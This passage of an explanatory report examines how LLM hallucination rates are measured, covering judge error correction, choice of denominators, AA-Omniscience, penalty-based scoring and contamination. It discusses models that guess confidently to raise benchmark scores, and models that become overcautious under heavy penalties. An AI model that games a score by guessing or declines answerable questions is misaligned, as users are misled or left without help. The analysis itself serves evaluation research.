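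Agreement of 88% does not mean that the reported hallucination rate is off by 12 percentage points, because missed hallucinations and false alarms partly cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between a model's true accuracy and the accuracy that a judge reports. For hallucinations it becomes

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

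Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the results are:

| True rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| 23% | 20.7% | 2.3% | 23.0% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 1.5% | 46.5% |

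This judge overstates rates below 23% and understates those above it. The distortion is worst for models with low true rates. At a true rate of 1%, about three-quarters of the answers the judge flags are sound. If a developer halves a model's true rate from 2% to 1%, the observed rate falls only from 4.7% to 3.9%.

Such figures are realistic for a recent judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 3% for GPT-5.4, although the task was to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar.

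Anyone who knows both quantities can recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

To estimate a judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a fairly poor judge, it takes about 200 labelled answers to narrow the uncertainty range to 10 percentage points. That range is narrow enough to distinguish 30% from 50%, but too wide to measure a rate near 1%. Suppose a judge wrongly flags three of 100 sound answers. Its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. An observed hallucination rate of 3.9% would then be compatible with any true rate from zero to about 3.6%, even if the judge's sensitivity were exactly 90%.

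### What Phare's validation measures

In Phare's validation, human reviewers usually agreed with the three-judge vote. Le Jeune and colleagues report agreement on 97.9% of answers about Wikipedia material, 97.0% of those about news, 95.2% in the debunking task and 94.9% of those about satire. For the two kinds of tool request, agreement was 96.1% and 98.0%.

For each of these checks, the reviewers graded roughly equal numbers of answers that the judges had passed and failed, usually about 50 of each. This shows how often each verdict is right, but calculating the sensitivity or the false-alarm rate also requires knowing what share of answers the judges pass.

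The reviewers found five errors among the 99 answers about satire, three of one kind and two of the other. Suppose that 3 of every 50 passed answers were wrongly passed and 2 of every 50 failed answers were wrongly failed. If the judges pass 800 of a model's 1,000 answers, 48 of the passed answers and 192 of the 200 failed answers are hallucinations. The judges have then caught 192 of 240 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 80%, and they report a hallucination rate of 20% when the true rate is 24%. If they pass only 500 answers, the same error rates give a sensitivity of 94%. These estimates rest on only five errors, so they are very rough.

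### When the judge's errors differ between models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that a judge's mistakes can affect some models much more than others and change their ranking, even after a correction.

Suppose model A hallucinates in 20% of its answers and model B in 18%. The judge catches 90% of the hallucinations from both, but it wrongly flags 3% of A's sound answers and 8% of B's, perhaps because B uses unfamiliar wording. The observed rates are 20.4% for A and 22.8% for B. If the researchers measured the judge's errors only on A, their correction gives 20.0% for A and 22.7% for B, so B still appears to hallucinate more than A.

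Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions in two subjects, and rated each judge by its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate. This score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when judging Gemma's. In one of the two subjects, applying the same correction for judge errors to both models produced a confident result that favored the wrong model. The remedy is to label a sample of answers from each model, which costs more.

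Phare's three judges are also among the 17 models tested, so a judge could favour its own answers. Each judge has only one of the three votes, which limits the effect. But the published agreement rates combine answers from different models, so readers cannot tell from them whether the judges treated some models more leniently.

### Checking a legal claim against the full opinion

A judge has an easier task when it receives the right source instead of having to search for it. Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested this in *When Citations Mislead?* with PARCEL, a set of 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. The claims imitate the summaries that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense".

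A language model wrote 849 claims that the decisions support, then altered them. About half of the final claims contradict the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing a dissent to the majority. Another quarter add something the decision does not contain, such as a precedent the court never cited. Seven models read each full decision and labelled every claim "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

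The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 97% accuracy, and all but one of the others reached at least 90%. Gemini may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz used it to collect the real examples and apparently also to write the claims.

| Claim | Models called it supported | Models called it refuted or not found |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Refuted | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| Not found | 15.4% | 84.6% |

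Models detected contradictions much more often than missing support. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 49% of the "not found" claims, which raised the average considerably. The other six accepted about 10% on average, still well above their rate for refuted claims. Invented precedents were the hardest type, with an average accuracy of 72%.

The difference can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each make unsupported claims 40% of the time, but one contradicts its sources while the other adds plausible details. A judge with the average error rates in the table would report about 40% for the first and 35% for the second.

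Some of PARCEL's labels are debatable. One claim labelled "not found" describes an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision never uses those words and cites only the section of the traffic law that defines the offence. Most models accepted the claim. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the models relied on outside knowledge, but a lawyer might well call the description accurate.

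### Checking citations in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues set a harder task, in which the models also had to find the sources. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, which were unlikely to contain AI-written text, and planted errors in half of them. The errors included non-existent citations, real citations with the wrong case name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misreported holdings. They then added the 300 relabelled answers about holdings and used 390 of the resulting 1,300 items for testing.

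Five models worked as agents that could search CourtListener and the web for up to 30 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same task in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program. In the table below, recall (sensitivity) is the share of errors that a system found, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
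| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of flags for each real error. GPT-5, run as an agent, raised about twice as many flags as there were errors, and Gemini four times as many. Claude raised about 17% fewer flags than there were errors. If researchers used these systems to measure a hallucination rate without correcting for the systems' mistakes, they would get very different rates from the same briefs.

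Precision would probably be lower in practice. About a quarter of the citations in the full set contain an error, a far higher share than in a carefully written brief. In such a brief, the systems would have fewer errors to find and more correct citations they could wrongly flag.

GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misreported holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the page numbers of the official printed reports. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating a failed search.

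Gaps in the CourtListener database caused false alarms here, as in the Ukrainian study. CourtListener returned no result for 132 correct citations in the test set. Gemini flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed many of the rest through other searches.

The agent also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs. The benchmark labels unaltered citations as correct, so each of these findings counted as a false alarm unless the team changed the labels.

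## How verdicts become a hallucination rate

Even if a benchmark's checker makes no mistakes, turning its verdicts into a hallucination rate requires choosing whether to count single claims or whole answers, and what to divide the errors by. These choices can change the rate several-fold for the same answers.

### Three rates from the same verdicts

A model receives 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30.

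| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10/100 | 10% |
| Attempted answers | 10/70 | 14.3% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 10/40 | 25% |

The 10% is how often someone who asks such questions gets a false answer. Dahl and colleagues also divided by all questions, so abstentions lowered their rates as much as correct answers did. The 14.3% is the share of the model's answers that are false. The 25% is how often the model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, when it doesn't give the right answer.

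This last rate can rise as a model improves. Suppose a new version correctly answers 20 of the 30 questions that the old one declined, and nothing else changes. It now has 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Wrong answers are still 10% of all questions, and their share of attempted answers has fallen from 14.3% to 11.1%, but their share of the questions not answered correctly has doubled from 25% to 50%.

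Two OpenAI models show how much the choice matters in practice. Kalai and colleagues give their verdicts on SimpleQA, from which the last two rows follow:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini ranks slightly above GPT-5-thinking-mini by accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini's 26% error rate also makes it look more reliable than it was, since more than half of the answers it attempted were wrong.

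### Claims and whole answers

Long answers raise a different problem, because one answer can contain both true and false claims. If each claim has a probability q of being false, and errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

With 3% of claims false and 20 claims per answer, this is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%.

| False claims | Answers of 5 claims with an error | Answers of 20 claims with an error | Answers of 50 claims with an error |
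|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 78% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

A reader who takes a single fact from a 20-claim memo has a 3% risk of relying on an error, but a lawyer who files the whole memo has a 46% risk of including at least one, assuming errors are independent.

Errors in real answers are rarely independent. A model that knows little about a subject will get several things wrong in the same answer, and a mistaken date can lead to a mistaken deadline. For a given claim-level rate, this clustering lowers the share of answers that contain an error. Suppose 90% of answers concern familiar subjects, with 1% of their claims false, and 10% concern obscure ones, with 21% false. The claim-level rate is still 3%, but only about 26% of 20-claim answers contain an error.

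If 3% of claims are false and each answer contains 20 claims, anywhere from 3% to 60% of answers could contain an error. The share is 3% if every false claim is in an answer that is entirely false, and 60% if no answer has more than one false claim. A benchmark therefore has to count the answers with errors directly.

Clustering also makes a measured claim-level rate less certain. If each conversation supplies m claims, and r is the correlation between errors in the same conversation, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

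1 + (m − 1) × r

HalluHard judges up to 15 claims in each of 100 conversations per domain. Suppose, for illustration, that every conversation has 15 judged claims and that the correlation between verdicts in the same conversation, r, is 0.2. The variance of the hallucination rate would be 3.8 times as large as if the verdicts were independent, and the margin of error around a rate of 30% would grow from 2.3 percentage points to about 4.5.

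Fan and colleagues' published averages combine the share of claims that fail in law, research and medicine with the share of whole answers that fail in programming. They score programming answers as a whole because an answer may define its own functions, which a web search cannot find. A programming answer fails if it installs or imports a nonexistent package, calls a nonexistent function, or gives a function invented arguments. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same rate in medicine (29.2%) and programming (29.0%), but these rates describe very different levels of reliability. If 29.2% of medical claims failed independently, about 99% of medical answers with 13 claims would contain a failure, compared with 29.0% of programming answers.

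### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that reports several of these quantities side by side. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six domains: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

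An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes those that are ambiguous or too easy. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask about a Privy Council case from 2020. Every answer is short, such as a name, date or number, so the benchmark tests whether a model knows a point of law, but not whether it can support an argument with sources.

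The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then gives one of four verdicts. If the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues calculate two main scores from these verdicts:

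index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions)

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds. The hallucination rate, like the 25% in the example above, excludes correct answers from the denominator.

A model can have a low hallucination rate even when most of its answers are wrong. In the original tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and had one of the lower hallucination rates, 26%. That rate is a share of the 84% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 58% of its attempts were wrong.

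In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* currently ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting first, with an index (now called the net score) of 67 and 79% of questions right. The difference between those figures is the share of all questions it got wrong, about 12%. Wrong answers therefore make up more than half of the 21% it did not get right, which puts its hallucination rate between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding.

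Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that the lowest rate on the older question set was 1%, for the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B. Models of that size cannot store many obscure facts, so they presumably achieved these rates by declining most questions.

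### What 4.2% means for Gemini 4 Carbon

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Carbon as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions". The figure agrees with the rounded 4% from Artificial Analysis, but the description is wrong because 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly, rather than of all questions.

Carbon answered roughly 1.4% to 2.3% of all questions wrongly. Voss compares it with models that got at least 45% of questions right, so at most 55% of its replies were not correct, and 4.2% of 55% is 2.3%. The lower figure comes from its net score, which cannot be above 64 because versions of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three places, with scores from 64 to 67. That limits Carbon's accuracy to about 66%, so at least about 34% of its replies were not correct, and 4.2% of 34% is 1.4%.

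Carbon therefore gave false answers to roughly 1.4% to 2.3% of the questions, at most about half the rate the article implies. It also left between a third and just over half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, which readers cannot tell from the headline figure. Voss appears to make the same mistake with Grok 4.2, which the article says hallucinated on about 22% of questions in the same benchmark.

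### Why scoring without a penalty rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason hallucinations persist after developers have tried to train them away. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains has none. Over many such questions, the guessing model gives about 364 wrong birthdays for every correct one and still scores higher.

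"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model judge scores answers from 1 to 10 and may score an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and decide which version of a model to release, so they may reject a technique that lowers accuracy by making a model abstain more.

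A penalty changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. A model with a probability p of being right expects

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is above zero, and answering therefore beats abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
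| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Med-HALT uses the quarter-point penalty, and AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

Giving credit for abstentions has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

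No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because some errors do more harm than others. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, contrasts a made-up meaning for an acronym with a false statement of how many people a lift can carry. It proposes "open rubrics", in which each question comes with its scoring rule. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

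AA-Omniscience shows why the scoring rule has to be stated. If each wrong answer deducted 9 points, Claude Fable 5.2's results would give it a score of about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, below the zero it would get for never answering. That score would be unfair to the model, because the original prompt told models to prefer abstaining to a wrong answer but did not give the size of the penalty. With a 9-point penalty stated in the prompt, a model might have declined more questions.

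Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded it.

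They then stated the rule in each prompt, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, and the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, a model using the safeguard never abstained and instead chose the better of its two answers, so the gain there doesn't show that abstaining can improve plain accuracy.

### Objections, and the cost of abstaining

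Kalai and colleagues argue that better models with better search will not make the problem disappear, because some questions, such as one about an unlisted birthday, have no answer that a model could find. Search can also fail, and when it does, plain accuracy scoring still rewards a guess.

Another objection is that hallucination benchmarks with penalties already exist. Kalai and colleagues answer that a few specialised tests have little influence compared with the many popular ones that reward guessing, so the popular ones need to change. Artificial Analysis has taken a step in that direction by including AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking of models. Accuracy counts for 10% of the ranking and avoiding hallucinations for only 5%, but a model that guesses freely now loses some of that 5%.

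Penalties can also make models too cautious. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 85% sure should decline to answer. Over 100 such questions, it would withhold 85 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones. That may be sensible when the questions are about drug doses but wasteful when a researcher checks every answer anyway. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that when AA-Omniscience first appeared, a model that declined every question would have ranked above all but three of the 36 models tested.

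The standard formula treats an abstention as costless, although a user who gets no answer has to look elsewhere or go without. If this costs the user k points, answering pays when

p > (L − k) / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, deducting 1 point for an abstention lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 50%. Kalai and colleagues' proposal allows for this, since whoever sets the rule can choose a lower threshold. In ordinary use, though, few people will write a scoring rule into their questions, so the company running the chatbot would have to choose one for them.

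A more serious problem is that a threshold works only if a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. In the SimpleQA experiment without the safeguard, all four models were so overconfident that they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had never answered, even though the prompt stated the rule. Alrajeh's models gave 91% of their wrong legal citations a confidence of at least 0.8, so an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident might have prevented very few of them.

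Kalai and colleagues concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories, since a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means. They suit long answers even less. Applying the threshold to each claim would help, because the model could drop only the sentences it doubts. The penalty would then also have to apply to each claim, and the score would have to include some credit for completeness to stop models from writing almost nothing.

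The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour an existing safeguard, but Kalai and colleagues did not retrain the models under different rules. Whether changing the main benchmarks would reduce hallucination in released models depends on how closely developers follow those scores.

### Why Phare and HalluHard disagree about progress

Phare's second version found little or no improvement between generations of models, while Fan and colleagues conclude that newer models hallucinate less. The findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different models. For OpenAI, Berenstein compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, whereas HalluHard's main evidence about generations is a comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5.2:

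| HalluHard, no search or reasoning | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 52.8% | 46.4% |
| Research | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| Medicine | 92.8% | 72.7% |
| Average | 78.9% | 66.2% |

With reasoning on, the average fell by a similar amount, from 72.7% to 60.9%. Fan and colleagues also cite the Claude 4.5 family, in which Opus does better than Sonnet and Sonnet better than Haiku, but those models differ in size rather than generation. Both findings would be right if OpenAI's models made little progress up to GPT-5 and more after it.

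The tasks also differ. Phare tests whether a model resists falsehoods in single exchanges, while HalluHard requires several referenced answers in a row. A model that has learned more papers and guidelines can cite them more accurately without being more likely to express doubt about a satirical story.

Phare counts prompts that a model passes, and HalluHard counts cited claims that fail. If the share of a model's claims that were false fell from 10% to 5%, a claim-level rate would halve. But if each answer made 20 independent claims, the share of answers with at least one false claim would fall only from 88% to 64%, so a test that passed or failed whole answers would show a smaller relative improvement.

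The treatment of abstentions may matter most for Phare's factuality task, where the judges can choose only "correct" or "incorrect", and an admission of ignorance can hardly count as correct. Under this scoring, GPT-5-thinking-mini would get 22% on SimpleQA and the older o4-mini 24%, which looks like no progress even though GPT-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many false answers. The treatment of abstentions cannot explain Phare's flat results on satire, however, because admitting ignorance usually passes there. HalluHard skips expressions of uncertainty, so a model improves its rate if it replaces a doubtful claim with an admission that it is unsure.

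Running the same old and new models on both benchmarks would show how much each difference contributes. AA-Omniscience already allows a comparison over time on one set of questions. The best index on its original 6,000 questions rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 before version 1.1 replaced them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that a grading change in August 2026 raised scores slightly across the tests it affected, but that increase was far too small to explain the rise.

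Even here, the denominator affects what counts as progress. The following figures for two Anthropic models come from their published accuracy and index, and ignore partly correct answers in the row on attempts:

| | Claude 4.1 Opus | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36% | 67% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 31% | 24% |
| Wrong, share of attempted answers | 46% | 26% |
| Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | 49% | 73% |

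Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly than the older model and gave fewer false answers. But when it did not answer correctly, it was more likely than the older model to give a false answer instead of declining. Its gains came from broader factual knowledge, and it had become worse at detecting gaps in that knowledge.

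## From test results to real-world misinformation

A hallucination rate applies to the questions in the benchmark. To estimate how much false information people rely on, researchers also need the mix of questions people ask, the model's error rate on each kind, the product and settings in use, and the share of errors that someone catches in time.

### A worked example

Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are obscure and half are common. A model gets 40% of the obscure questions wrong and 2% of the common ones, so the benchmark reports

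0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%

If only 5% of the questions people really ask are obscure, the error rate in use is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

If users then catch 80% of the errors before relying on them, an uncaught false answer remains for 0.2 × 3.9%, or about 0.8%, of questions. The result depends heavily on the mix:

| Obscure share of real questions | Wrong answers | Wrong answers left after users catch 80% |
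|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 21% | 4.2% |

The model is equally reliable in every row. A general chatbot might belong near the top of the table, and a legal aid clinic that handles unusual local cases near the bottom. Even a rate of 0.8% produces about 8,000 uncaught false answers over a million questions.

In general,

uncaught errors as a share of questions = Σ w × e × (1 − c)

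For each kind of question, w is its share of all real questions, e is the model's error rate on it, and c is the share of those errors that someone catches. The sum covers every kind of question.

People probably catch mistakes more easily when they know the subject. Suppose users in the example catch 95% of the errors on common questions but only 66% of those on obscure ones. They still catch about 80% of errors overall, but the obscure questions, which make up 5% of all questions, now account for almost 90% of the uncaught errors.

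Error rates have to be measured on the product people use. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard from 71.5% to 30.6%, so a rate measured without search is a poor guide to a chatbot that searches by default. Liu and colleagues came closer to real use by counting invented case citations in legal documents written by ChatGPT. All eight models they tested had been the default for free users, who probably include many people without lawyers. However, the 92 prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had already found hallucinations, so the results don't apply to legal drafting in general.

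### Rare facts, hard questions and false premises

Dahl and colleagues' balanced sample of court cases was a sensible way to find out how a model's knowledge varies, but it doesn't represent the questions users ask. People probably ask about *Miranda v. Arizona* far more often than about a randomly chosen district court decision from 1910, and giving famous cases more weight would lower the models' average error rates. But people without lawyers may need obscure local decisions, and weighting the cases to match their needs might raise the average error rates.

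Selecting difficult questions can have an even larger effect. If designers write 1,000 questions, a model gets 50 wrong, and they keep only those 50, the model's error rate is 5% on the original questions and 100% on the finished benchmark. SimpleQA, the FACTS closed-book test and LexAgentHallu filtered their questions by whether models had failed them, although none used exactly this rule.

Tests with deliberately misleading questions need a similar adjustment. Every prompt in Phare's debunking task contains a false claim. If a model accepts 20% of such claims but only 3% of real prompts contain one, accepting them leads to bad answers to 0.6% of real prompts. The 3% is an illustration, and a real adjustment would need a count from actual conversations.

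### Memorised questions, lay wording and follow-ups

Contamination can make a model look more reliable on a benchmark than it is in use. Once test questions and answers are online, developers may collect them as training data, and the model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Users' own questions are less likely to be in that data, so users may encounter a higher error rate than the benchmark measured.

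In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this rule, 13.8% were contaminated. The true share may be higher, because the search covered only part of the web and could not detect reworded copies. However, finding a question online does not prove that a model trained on it.

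Researchers tested six models on reworded versions of 100 questions. When the new wording described a person or thing without naming it, average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original wording to 54.5%. In law, it fell from 63.5% to 43.7%.

The law result comes from only about 17 questions. The new versions of the questions also describe things without naming them, which adds a step, so part of the drop may reflect greater difficulty. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was the only model whose accuracy did not fall on them. Reddy and Karmakar link the large drop in law to heavy contamination, but their list of the 15 most contaminated subjects does not include professional law. They point instead to accounting, another professional subject.

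Another experiment gives stronger evidence of memorisation. The researchers hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked the models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time. Some wrong options are easy to guess from the others, but most would be hard to reproduce exactly without having seen the question. The study's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, is less convincing because it includes questions in which a model filled in a single missing word, which models can often do from context.

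Like MMLU, which does not measure hallucination, Med-HALT and parts of the legal test sets use exam material that models may have seen. Giskard keeps most of Phare's prompts private for this reason, and Artificial Analysis removed its published questions from AA-Omniscience.

Test questions are often unusually clear. A bar exam question states the relevant facts, while a tenant may write only that the landlord has changed the locks and ask whether that is legal. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers often cannot use legal terms and fall back on everyday language or popular misconceptions. It predicts that models will often build their answers on a user's mistaken premise, but presents this as a plausible assumption rather than a measurement. The prediction fits the results of Sadi and colleagues, whose models gave a larger share of wrong answers when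 a question left out its subject.

Many benchmarks also test only one answer, while someone drafting a legal brief may go through dozens of exchanges. In HalluHard's legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates rose over the course of three answers. The chatbots in RIT's study often abandoned a correct answer after a nudge from the user.

No one knows how much the opposing biases cancel out, so there is no standard factor for converting a benchmark score into a real-world rate. Some researchers have instead looked for hallucinations in finished documents.

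### Hallucinated references in published papers

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for works that do not exist. They estimate that four collections of papers would gain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

| Collection | Papers checked | References checked | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
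| arXiv: mathematics, physics, computer science | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv: biology | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN: social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central: journal articles | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The first three collections consist of preprints, papers that authors post before or without peer review. The PubMed Central papers are a 10% sample of recent articles. PubMed Central's monthly figure, which makes up almost two-thirds of the monthly total, appears to be scaled up from that sample to the full collection. The annual figure is also partly a projection, because the data end in August and the team assumed that the trend continued.

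The checking program extracts each reference's title and looks for a similar one in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research. This matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries unlikely to be academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Better title extraction reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

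A reference that still has no match may be genuine, because formatting errors and gaps in the catalogues left some references unmatched even before ChatGPT existed. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply in 2023. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as a baseline and attribute only the excess to language models. As a hypothetical example, if 0.5% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.8% have none now, the estimated hallucination rate is 0.3%. The method does not identify which of the unmatched references are hallucinated.

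The team checked the matching by inspecting unmatched references by hand and repeating the estimates with different methods, which gave similar results. They also found higher hallucination rates in fields whose arXiv abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). The same pattern held for individual papers.

The estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. It would be too high if authors had started citing more works missing from the catalogues, and too low if AI tools had also corrected some human mistakes. Because the rise is linked with AI-assisted writing, changing citation habits are unlikely to explain all of it.

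The count also leaves out a lot. It covers only titles that do not exist, so it misses real papers cited for findings they do not contain. It may also miss invented titles that are each cited by several papers, because the Google Scholar step could accept them as real. The team found a growing number of works that have Google Scholar entries only because other papers cite them.

Most affected papers contain only a few hallucinated references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This suggests that the problem comes from many authors accepting some of a model's suggestions without checking them, rather than from a few authors producing papers full of invented references. Hallucinated references were more common in papers by small teams and by authors with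 few earlier publications.

The audit gives some evidence of how many errors later checks catch. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The moderators seem to remove many of the others by rejecting papers that also have other faults. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Review and editing therefore removed only about 15%, far below the 80% in the worked example. But these figures exclude references that authors checked and deleted before submitting.

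### Court decisions about fabricated citations

The best-known count of AI hallucinations in court filings is *AI Hallucination Cases*, by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Most concern fake citations, but some involve other AI-generated arguments.

The list contained 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. On 23 November, the total was 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

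A case enters the database only if the court addresses the matter in more than a passing reference. An opponent's allegation alone is not enough. Charlotin uses personal judgement to make some exceptions for decisions in which no one confirmed the alleged use of AI. Cases reach the database through tips from readers, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

A fabricated citation therefore appears in the count only if someone notices it, a judge discusses it in a decision, and the decision can be found. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The legal technology company Vaquill reports that the list had 1,492 American cases out of 2,184 in October 2026. Easier access to records may explain that high proportion as much as the conduct of American lawyers does.

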